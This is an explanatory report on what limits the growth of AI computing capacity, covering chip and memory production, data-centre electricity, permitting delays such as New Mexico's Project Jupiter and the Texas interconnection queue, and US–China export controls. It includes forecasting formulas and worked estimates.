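Higher prices can hardly raise the supply of advanced wafers, or of most HBM, before late 2028, because a plant that isn't under construction yet probably won't produce much by then. For two years, a forecaster can therefore assume that nearly all of that supply will come from plants that are already open or under construction. Making either product requires EUV machines, which have a single supplier and must be ordered well ahead.

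Packaging capacity is more flexible. TSMC raised its capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month during 2025, so a forecaster might treat packaging capacity as fixed for one year but not for two.

The share of processor wafers that goes to AI responds most strongly to price. Nvidia can pay more for a wafer than a phone maker can, and AI designers used only about a tenth of the supply in 2025. Some phone processors may also move to TSMC's new 2 nanometre lines, which would free 3 nanometre wafers for AI.

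Memory supply has some slack of this kind too. HBM makers also produce memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and could probably shift some of that capacity to AI. Makers of those products already saw memory prices rise in 2025. Chip designers can also use less memory per chip, though this limits the work each chip can do. Raising packaging yields won't help much, since they are already around 95 per cent.

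A model should use narrow ranges for total wafer and memory production over the next two years, and a wide range for AI's share of the wafers.

### Retirement and speed per watt

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. This makes little difference while sales are growing quickly. Scrapping every chip sold before 2024 would have reduced the stock at the end of 2025 by about 8 per cent.

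Chip retirement would matter a great deal if sales growth slowed. If sales grow g-fold every year, the share of all chips ever sold that are more than L years old is g^(−L). Chips over four years old make up less than 3 per cent of the total when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, but 35 per cent when sales grow 1.3-fold. A model of what happens when chip production stalls therefore needs a retirement rate. Four years is a reasonable starting point for chips that train the most capable AI models, since developers typically publish the last such model trained on a leading chip 3.9 years after the chip's release. The same chip can be used for longer to run models for users.

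Speed per watt needs its own parameter because it doesn't always change in the same direction as speed per chip. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have the same 8-bit speed, but the B200 is rated at 1,200 watts and the B300 at 1,400. Compared with an H100, the B200 does 47 per cent more 8-bit work per watt and the B300 only 26 per cent more. The B300's advantages are in memory and lower-precision arithmetic.

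Even the long-run efficiency trend is unclear. *What you need to know about AI chips* says that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40 per cent a year and doubles every 2.7 years. But growth of 40 per cent a year would double it in about two years, and doubling every 2.7 years is growth of only 29 per cent a year. For the same compute three years ahead, a forecaster who uses the lower rate will predict 27 per cent more electricity use than one who uses the higher rate.

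If all the chips in the packaging calculation were B300s, they would draw about 18 gigawatts at full load, compared with 23 for H100s with the same total speed. Including Epoch AI's allowance for servers, networking, cooling and losses, the B300s would need about 45 gigawatts of facility power.

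## How much electricity can reach the chips, and how soon?

If memory limits chip production in 2026, the chips made that year would need about 33 gigawatts of facility power instead of 45. A hardware forecast therefore has to convert gigawatts into computation and estimate how many gigawatts builders can add each year.

### From gigawatts to training runs

The amount of computation in a training run is:

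FLOP = (power ÷ watts per chip) × speed × utilisation × duration

Power here means facility power, so the watts per chip include overhead. Speed is the chip's theoretical FLOP per second, utilisation is the fraction of that speed achieved in training, and duration is in seconds.

In 2024, Epoch AI put the peak demand of an H100 at 1,700 watts, of which the chip itself accounts for 700. One gigawatt can therefore run about 590,000 H100s. Each does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

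590,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about four times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run as of October 2025.

Including overhead, a B300 needs about 3,400 watts, so a gigawatt can power only 290,000 of them. Each is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the same run would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a gain of only a quarter. With B200s, it would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

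Numerical precision can affect these estimates more than the choice of chip, because the chips work twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), 10 gigawatts power 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 chips, which do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. The H100 calculation gives 2 × 10²⁸ for the same power. Epoch AI's speed per chip matches Nvidia's 8-bit rating, which doubles its total, while its lower utilisation of 30 per cent reduces it by a quarter. The rest of the difference comes from the hardware, which does about 1.7 times as much computation per watt.

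The formula can also give the power that a training run of a given size needs. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

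The assumption about how long training runs last is the weakest, because a developer who trains for a year misses the better methods developed during that year. Runs would have to lengthen by 20 per cent a year, the top of the 10 to 20 per cent range that Epoch AI later forecast. If they lengthened by 10 per cent a year, the same run would need about 9.5 gigawatts.

### How much electricity AI uses now

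The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up from 270 in 2020, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates reported by Our World in Data. The 2025 figure is equivalent to an average of 55 gigawatts. The Energy Institute's figure is 788 terawatt-hours, but it includes cryptocurrency mining.

AI's share of data centre electricity is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts. If four-fifths of those chips were in use, they would need 24 gigawatts at full load. Data centres overall draw only about 40 to 60 per cent of their rated power on average. At that rate, AI would be using 10 to 14 gigawatts, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total. AI chips may well be busier than ordinary servers, so their share could be higher, up to 43 per cent at full load.

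Average power use is the right number for energy bills and emissions, but construction has to be planned around full load because a site needs enough power for its busiest hours.

In the United States, data centres use about 7 per cent of electricity and caused about half the growth in demand in 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*, which reports on an IEA review.

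### What the grid has left

Power from the grid is usually cheaper than power generated on site, but the American grid has little spare capacity at peak hours. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis study (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), subtracts peak demand and required reserves from the generating capacity that grid operators count as reliable. It finds that the remainder is close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, the capacity auction for 2027–28 left a reserve margin of 14.4 per cent, below the target of 20 per cent.

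SemiAnalysis expects power companies to add about 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity a year, rising to more than 20 by the end of the decade. It expects new American data centres to add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. Factories and other customers will also need some of the new supply. The forecasts come from proprietary models that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders can't easily check them.

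Solar panels and batteries each add more than 20 gigawatts of rated capacity a year, but they will provide little of the new reliable capacity. Solar panels in a region all produce at about the same hours, so each new one helps less in the evening. Four-hour batteries cover brief shortages, but once a grid has enough of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages.

Data centres could draw much more power from the existing grid if they cut their demand at peak hours. A Duke University study found room for 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they gave up 0.25 per cent of their yearly electricity, equivalent to switching off for 22 hours a year. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's finding of almost no spare capacity, because SemiAnalysis measured capacity at peak hours, when the Duke study assumes data centres would cut their demand.

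Data centres that cut their demand when power is scarce would lose little computing time compared with the years they would wait for a new power plant. Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mother Jones (2025) that the United States could have 100 gigawatts more data centres "by doing absolutely nothing", though he was launching a company to promote such arrangements. But *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that no framework rewards large users for these cuts. A forecaster shouldn't count the full 76 gigawatts until grid operators offer faster connections in return for flexibility.

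### Building new supply

Many developers now generate power on site, or "behind the meter", mostly from natural gas. The table combines figures from two SemiAnalysis studies, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) and one by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. It also includes Epoch AI's 2024 figure for the cost of a large gas plant.

| Gas equipment | Lead time | Cost per kilowatt | Backlog and limits |
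|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | 4–6 years from planning | About $900 in 2024, before later price rises | Turbines take 3–4 years to arrive, compared with about 18 months in the past |
| Aeroderivative turbines (adapted jet engines) | 18–36 months, sometimes 12 for small ones | $1,700–2,000 | Factories have heavy order books, but installation takes only 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbines | 12–36 months, or less than 12 if used | $1,500–1,800 | Heat-resistant blades and cores are scarce |
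| Piston engines | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | Larger engines can take 10 months to install |

Combined-cycle plants use the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a second turbine. They burn the least fuel per unit of electricity but take the longest to build, so data-centre developers often choose smaller machines. xAI avoided the wait by renting truck-mounted turbines and engines. It brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). But the number of machines available to rent is limited, and a turbine also needs a gas supply and an air permit.

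Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, can start working within weeks of delivery. SemiAnalysis reports that Google plans to install 900 megawatts of Bloom Energy fuel cells in Wyoming and 930 megawatts of aeroderivative turbines at another site. Google was previously the large technology company most reluctant to use on-site gas. Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power in the first part of 2026.

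Developers can build solar farms in under two years, and the panels are cheap, but it is hard to run a data centre on them through the night and the winter. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, who wrote AI 2027's compute forecast, estimates that each gigawatt of data centre needs 4 to 7 gigawatts of panels as well as many batteries. That could take 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers with panels that follow the sun, or only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers with fixed panels. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power* quotes Jigar Shah, a former energy official, who considers solar and storage "the only way" to meet growing demand. The amount of gas equipment developers are buying suggests otherwise, although solar can reduce how much gas they burn.

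Nuclear power will add little before 2030. Mother Jones reports that Microsoft agreed to spend $16 billion to restart Three Mile Island, a closed plant in Pennsylvania. That sum probably covers years of electricity as well as the repairs, so it isn't comparable with the construction costs in the table. Few other closed plants are suitable for a restart. Amazon and Google are backing small modular reactors, but those are years away.

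Grid-connected projects also need transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which cuts off the current when something fails. In 2024, Epoch AI put the wait for transformers at up to two years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues now put it at three to four years for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. They describe utilities that promise a data centre power in 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because they can't get transformers or high-voltage circuit breakers in time. A model that counts only generators will miss these delays.

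On-site power has become more attractive partly because AI developers tolerate more interruptions than banks or websites do. Meta aims to keep many of its newest AI data centres running 99 per cent of the time, which allows more than three days of downtime a year, and builds them without backup generators. Omitting the generators saves about $1 billion per gigawatt.

### Spreading one training run over several sites

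A single 10-gigawatt site would need more power than the largest American power plant, which has a capacity of roughly 7 gigawatts. To see whether a developer could train one model at many smaller sites instead, Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 gas plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Rock Springs in Maryland has the most, because it runs only at peak times and produces 2 per cent of what it could in a year.

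Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange updates, combine them and start the next batch. The model in this example trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, or 1.8 million batches. To finish in 100 days, the sites must process a batch every 4.8 seconds.

Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel round the 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Sending the updates brings the total to about 220 milliseconds per batch, less than 5 per cent of the processing time. The run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and even more for the chips.

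The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained on batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, the sites would have to exchange updates every 270 milliseconds, and the 220 milliseconds each exchange takes would make the run about 80 per cent longer unless the sites could overlap communication with computation. A faster network would reduce the delay, but the signal's travel time alone would still add about 9 per cent.

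Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Serving users and running separate experiments, which together use most of the compute, are easier to divide than a single training run because they don't require all the chips to exchange updates every few seconds.

A local power limit is therefore a weak reason to expect slower AI progress. But 23 sites together use as much electricity as one large campus, so spreading the chips across them doesn't remove a national shortage. Epoch AI doubts that these plants would offer all their spare capacity and expects developers to prefer large single sites while they can get them.

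### Is power the binding constraint?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Epoch AI also thought in 2024 that power would probably be the first limit on training. But by December 2025 it had published a newsletter, listed in its *AI energy use*, on why power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". Ostrovsky thinks American supply will probably keep up with demand.

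The optimists' main argument is that AI companies can afford to pay much more for power. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, power generation makes up only about 7 per cent of the cost of a data centre, while chips make up 60 to 70 per cent. Paying twice as much for generation would therefore raise the total cost by only about 7 per cent. The three largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines with a total capacity of about 100 gigawatts. If AI companies paid $200 billion instead, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of those manufacturers' capital spending at the current rate.

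Waiting for electricity costs a data centre much more than the electricity itself. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion a year. On-site gas generation costs $1.5 billion to $2 billion per gigawatt, about two months of that revenue. Buying electricity also costs little by comparison. HEC Paris reports a scenario for 2035 in which American data centres with 113 gigawatts of planned capacity pay about $85 billion a year for electricity, or about $750 million per gigawatt.

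A buyer can't always get power by offering more. According to American Affairs, regulators set most utilities' prices according to average cost, so a data centre willing to pay triple can't easily outbid other customers for grid access. Turbine makers are cautious about adding capacity because they expanded in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to soar, and suffered heavily when it didn't. A new factory needs decades of steady orders to pay for itself, and it takes time to build even if an AI company guarantees the orders.

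Power does not yet seem to be the tightest limit. If it were, unused chips would probably pile up and buyers would lose interest in ordering more. CSIS does point to companies that hold chips without enough power to run them. But chip sales are still growing fast, and customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new memory lines, which would make little sense if they expected most of the extra chips to stay switched off. The IT power of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

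A rough comparison of the power needed by new chips with the capacity of new data centres also shows no large gap so far. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If all the chips were as efficient as the B300, they would need 28 gigawatts, about 20 of them in the United States if it received its usual 72 per cent of the chips. If chips enter service six months after sale, these would do so during 2026, when SemiAnalysis expects 21 gigawatts of new American data centres. Supply is tighter than these figures suggest, because many of the chips were less efficient than the B300 and some of the new data centres are for other work.

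Past forecasts of supply have been too cautious. In 2024, Epoch AI used utilities' plans to estimate that American AI data centres might have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. By the end of 2025, the American share of all AI chips sold would already have needed about 22 gigawatts at full load. The forecasts were too low partly because developers found suppliers that utilities rarely used. Pandey and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers, including a maker of ship engines, that each had orders for more than 400 megawatts of on-site generation for American data centres. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, sold 1.2 gigawatts of turbines to one customer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that the shortage of large turbines was far easier to get around than many had feared.

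So far, power has delayed individual projects and forced developers to pay for their own plants, but memory and packaging have probably done more to limit total compute. That could change within two years if demand grows as fast as SemiAnalysis expects. Ostrovsky extrapolates that American AI data centres will use 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. SemiAnalysis's forecast adds up to more than 200 gigawatts of new data centres from 2026 to 2030, if yearly additions grow steadily from 21 gigawatts to 84.

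Ostrovsky's total implies growth of less than 20 gigawatts a year, which new grid capacity, on-site gas and some flexibility at peak hours could plausibly supply. SemiAnalysis's total implies a market for more than 50 gigawatts of on-site equipment a year by 2029. The three largest turbine makers expect to deliver only about 20 gigawatts a year to all their customers, so most of the rest would have to come from new factories, smaller manufacturers and other technologies. Labour might run out before equipment does. The 1.2-gigawatt site at Abilene employed more than 5,000 people. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 417,000 workers, and the United States has 800,000 electricians.

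## How long do permits and grid connections take?

A large American data centre needs several approvals before it can run, even if its developer has already bought the chips and turbines. The table gives rough durations. Some of them are legal deadlines, which can be much shorter than the actual wait.

| Approval | What the authority decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Whether the land may hold a data centre | Usually months, or none on land already zoned for industry |
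| Air permit for on-site power | How much the power plant may pollute | In New Mexico, 90 days for a smaller source and 180 for a major one |
| Grid study and connection | Whether the grid can carry the load, and which upgrades it needs | Often two years or more, including the upgrades |
| Interstate gas pipeline | Whether to allow the pipeline, and where it may run | A few months by the fast route, often more than a year by the full one |
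| Federal environmental review | How much harm the project could do to land, water and historic sites | By law, one year for a short assessment and two for a full one |

The air-permit deadlines come from the New Mexico Environment Department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2025). The deadlines start only when the department accepts an application as complete, and reaching that point can take months. Grid connections are slow partly because the utility may have to build lines and substations after it finishes the study. For example, Helios II, an 830-megawatt project in Texas, got grid approval in January 2026 and is expected to receive power in 2028, according to Galaxy Digital's *Galaxy Provides Update on ERCOT Batch Zero Large Load Classifications* (2026).

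Developers can apply for most of these approvals at the same time, and can put up the buildings while they wait for the power plant's air permit. But grid upgrades have to follow the study, and a federal agency has to finish its environmental review before it approves a pipeline. Energisation, the moment when a finished data centre receives the power to run its chips, depends on the slowest branch:

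energisation date = latest of (buildings ready, power plant or grid connection ready, fuel supply ready)

Each date includes the time for approvals as well as construction. If each of the three dates has an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, the whole site has only a 51 per cent chance of being on time. The real figure is probably a bit higher, because delays tend to coincide when the same opponents or the same governor can hold up several approvals.

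China and the Gulf states probably approve sites faster. State-owned companies run most of their grids, and a government that wants a data centre can assign it land and power together. But these governments publish little about late or abandoned projects, so the size of the advantage is hard to estimate. Parts of Europe have been slower than the United States. Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres for a year in 2019, and around 2022 Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new ones near Dublin.

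### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a data centre campus for Oracle and OpenAI near Santa Teresa, in southern New Mexico. In November 2025 a company called Acoma applied to build two gas power plants for it, with 41 turbines in total. The Albuquerque Journal reported that Acoma proposed to cap emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at 249.97 tons a year for the West plant and 248.9 for the East.

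A plant of this kind that could emit 250 tons a year counts as a major source, so it faces a stricter review and the state has twice as long to decide. Without a cap, the West plant could have emitted up to 388 tons. The cap put it about 27 kilograms below the threshold, so Acoma argued in its application that the stricter review didn't apply. Colin Cox of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, objected that splitting the power supply into two plants got around the rules, since together they would emit almost 500 tons.

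In December 2025 the department ruled the West application incomplete. It wrote that a cap so close to the threshold was "not practically enforceable" and that 249.97 tons would affect the air as much as 250. Acoma had to propose a lower cap or apply as a major source. The New Mexico Environment Department later published a figure of 245 tons for each plant, so Acoma apparently chose the lower cap.

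Around the end of April 2026, the developers switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* puts the new plant's nitrogen oxide emissions at 37.2 tons a year, 92 per cent less than those of the two gas plants at their lower caps. The department intended to issue the permit by 25 August.

The fuel cells still needed a gas pipeline. In January the pipeline company Energy Transfer had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for fast approval of a 17-mile line from El Paso. The company wanted to start work in April and finish by August. The line would carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, enough for about 2.4 gigawatts if the fuel cells turn half of the gas's energy into electricity.

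The federal Bureau of Land Management used emergency powers to review 16 miles of the Green Chile gas pipeline's route in 14 days instead of a year, according to Source NM's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026). This saved little time, because New Mexico's land commissioner had refused access to another 0.63 miles in March (Source NM, *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline*, 2026) and refused again in July.

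In April, FERC staff objected that Energy Transfer had not obtained a statement from New Mexico's historic preservation office for its proposed pipeline. The office received the request the day after the objection, according to Source NM's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026). By August, Energy Transfer expected the pipeline to be delayed until 2027. In October, the state's attorney general told FERC that the commission's environmental assessment was inadequate because it left out the data centre the pipeline would serve, according to Source NM's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026).

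The air permit was late too. The state Supreme Court halted the process for a few weeks from 23 August. New modelling then put pollutant concentrations at twice what the developers had first calculated. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than 4,000 workers had nearly finished the buildings, but the power plant's site held only a truck with a sample of the 7,000 fuel cells that Oracle needs.

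That month Oracle revised the plant to cut emissions by about 35 per cent, which gave the department more to review. On 3 November the department and the developers asked to cancel the public hearing planned for December. The permit will probably slip into 2027, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). By then, more than 13 months will have passed since the project's first application, partly because of its own changes of plan.

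In September Oracle sent the campus's developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events beyond a company's control excuse it from some obligations. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) links the notice to the energy delays, and KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center* reports that Oracle wanted protection from higher costs. The notice is evidence of delay rather than cancellation, since Oracle was still redesigning the power plant and promoting the campus a month later.

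Satellite images of the buildings would have suggested that Jupiter was almost ready. A model that uses images to estimate when new capacity becomes available needs separate evidence that the site has power.

### Why the Texas queue is so long

An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for permission to connect to a grid. In Texas, requests from large users totalled more than 410 gigawatts in April 2026, 438 by June (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*) and 474 by August. About 90 per cent of the August total was for data centres. The state's record peak demand, set on 22 July, is 91 gigawatts (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*), up from 85.5.

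A request costs little compared with a data centre, so a developer can file several for the same project and build wherever it gets power first, or file before it has land, money or a tenant. Some requests are for the final size of a campus that will take many years to fill. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

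Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to filter out weak requests for grid connections. Applicants must prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and accept disconnection in an emergency (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, but not those in other states.

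According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most large projects also had to put up $50,000 per megawatt as security by 24 July to enter Batch Zero, the first group that the grid operator, ERCOT, will study together. For a gigawatt that is $50 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost without chips. Under a draft rule, a developer that withdraws would pay the utility's costs and recover only 20 per cent of the remaining security. This might deter a speculator with no backers, but a large technology company could easily afford places for several sites and keep only the best.

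ERCOT preliminarily admitted 362 grid connection requests, totalling 191.8 gigawatts, to Batch Zero and excluded 373, totalling more than 300 gigawatts (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). The admitted requests alone total more than twice ERCOT's record peak demand.

Even an admitted project may not get all the power requested for it. ERCOT lets "Base Load" projects keep their full capacity, but it may give "Studied Load" projects only part of the capacity requested. Galaxy Digital has about 1.6 gigawatts of Base Load and 2.6 gigawatts of Studied Load, including a 700-megawatt project that the company had submitted as Base Load.

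### Pauses and moratoria

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop approving data centre connections until they had audited the projects' power, water, finances and owners. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that ERCOT had postponed the Batch Zero study. The pause nominally affected about 427 gigawatts, or 90 per cent of the queue. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reported that projects outside ERCOT's territory, or with only on-site power, appeared to be exempt.

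In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and other permits for data centres, so developers could no longer avoid the pause by generating power on site. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first new permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. As of 3 December, ERCOT had answers from 95 per cent of the projects in its grid audit and planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The pause on grid connections will therefore last at least four months.

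Abbott's pause may not be the last. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, has promised a moratorium as soon as she takes office on 19 January. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she wants it to continue until lawmakers write stricter rules.

New Mexico's incoming governor, Deb Haaland, plans to pause large data centre development on her first day. A state legislator also plans a bill for a one-year moratorium, according to KSFR's *Students protest Project Jupiter as air quality permit moves forward & more* (2026). If the pause covers projects already under construction, it could affect Project Jupiter's capacity of about 2.4 gigawatts. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, which gives no figure for the capacity affected.

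Towns and counties have stopped considering applications too. A local halt probably reduces total capacity by less than the size of the blocked project, because the developer can often build in the next county instead, though moving is much harder once the buildings are up.

### Turning approvals into model inputs

A forecaster can estimate how much of the Texas queue will become data centres by starting from national demand:

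share built by 2030 = Texas's share of new US capacity × new US capacity ÷ Texas requests

Ostrovsky's extrapolation implies about 78 gigawatts of new AI data centres in the United States by 2030. SemiAnalysis's forecast, with steady growth in yearly additions, implies about 260 gigawatts, counting data centres of all kinds. If Texas gets a quarter of the new capacity, developers will build about 5 to 15 per cent of the 427 gigawatts by 2030.

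ERCOT's sorting of requests helps to divide this average by stage. If developers built 2 per cent of the excluded requests, they would have to build about 10 per cent of the admitted ones to match the lower average, and 35 per cent to match the higher one.

The table uses these figures for the first two stages. The other probabilities and all the delays are judgements based on the cases above, so a modeller should replace them as records of finished and abandoned projects accumulate. The delays are especially uncertain because analysts dispute how much of the capacity due in 2026 is late.

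| Stage | Chance of completion | Median delay after the announced date | One in ten waits longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the queue, outside a grid study | 2% by 2030 | Too uncertain to use | Too uncertain to use |
| Admitted to a grid study | 10–35% by 2030 | 18 months | 4 years |
| Power approved, construction not started | 70% | 12 months | 3 years |
| Buildings going up, power approval missing | 85% | 9 months | 30 months |
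| Buildings going up, power approved | 95% | 3 months | 12 months |

The delays should follow a skewed distribution, because a project can be years late but rarely opens much early. A lognormal curve with a median of nine months and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 30 months has a mean of 14 months. Assigning every project the median delay would therefore overestimate how much capacity opens on time.

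A forecaster can account for the developer's strength by adjusting the project's odds, p/(1 − p). A signed tenant and a record of finished sites might double the odds, which would raise a 22 per cent chance to 36 per cent. The lack of a tenant might halve them, which would lower it to 12 per cent. Kern finds that the Texas projects under construction tend to have their own power and a customer.

The source of power probably affects the delay more. xAI opened a data centre in 122 days using rented gas equipment, while Jupiter has waited over a year for an air permit. On-site gas should therefore have a shorter median delay than a grid connection, but a similar chance of a very long delay.

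A model also needs to include delays that affect many projects at once. If ten one-gigawatt sites in a state each have a 30 per cent chance of a one-year delay, the expected late capacity is three gigawatts whether or not the delays are independent. But all ten sites will almost never be late together if the delays are independent, whereas there is a 30 per cent chance of this if the cause is a governor's order that covers every site.

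Late sites reduce total compute only if the chips can't be installed elsewhere. While memory limits chip production, Oracle could send many of the chips meant for Jupiter to another site with power. If powered sites run short everywhere, compute grows more slowly only while the wait is getting longer. A constant six-month wait delays compute by six months but doesn't slow its growth. If the average wait lengthened from six months to 12 over two years, compute that would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year would grow only about twofold a year.

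## How can governments and conflict change the supply?

A governor can delay data centres in one state, but national governments decide which countries may buy AI chips, and a war over Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of them. These changes come suddenly, so a forecaster can't predict them by extrapolating past growth.

### What China may buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions include testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff and a limit on shipments to China of half the number shipped to American customers. Nvidia also wanted to sell its newer Blackwell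 chips in China, but the administration never agreed.

Beijing then restricted the imports itself. Its planning commission approves each purchase, and by August ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

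Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to prevent this. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

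The rule may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity. The department had also supported a bill that would let it regulate such rentals, which suggests it doubted that it already could.

A model can add up China's sources of compute:

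new Chinese compute = home production + legal imports + smuggled chips + compute rented abroad

China's legal imports of American chips are the smallest of three quantities: what the US government licenses, what the Chinese government admits, and what Chinese firms want to buy. For most of 2026 the Chinese government's limit was the lowest, so a forecaster who looked only at US policy would have overestimated imports.

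### What China makes itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. With the top of Epoch's range for Huawei and the bottom of its range for Nvidia, the share is still only 6 per cent. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much slower.

A shortage of HBM limits Huawei's production too. About half of its 1.5 million chips in 2026 use slower memory instead. Another third use foreign HBM from Huawei's stockpile or from smugglers, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

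Shortages like this can delay individual projects. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026, so the installation could easily take longer than planned.

Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, identified the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images and calculated how much heat it could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use. They found moving fans or water vapour at three of the four buildings with dense cooling, and concluded that those three were running. They then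 used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and use. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

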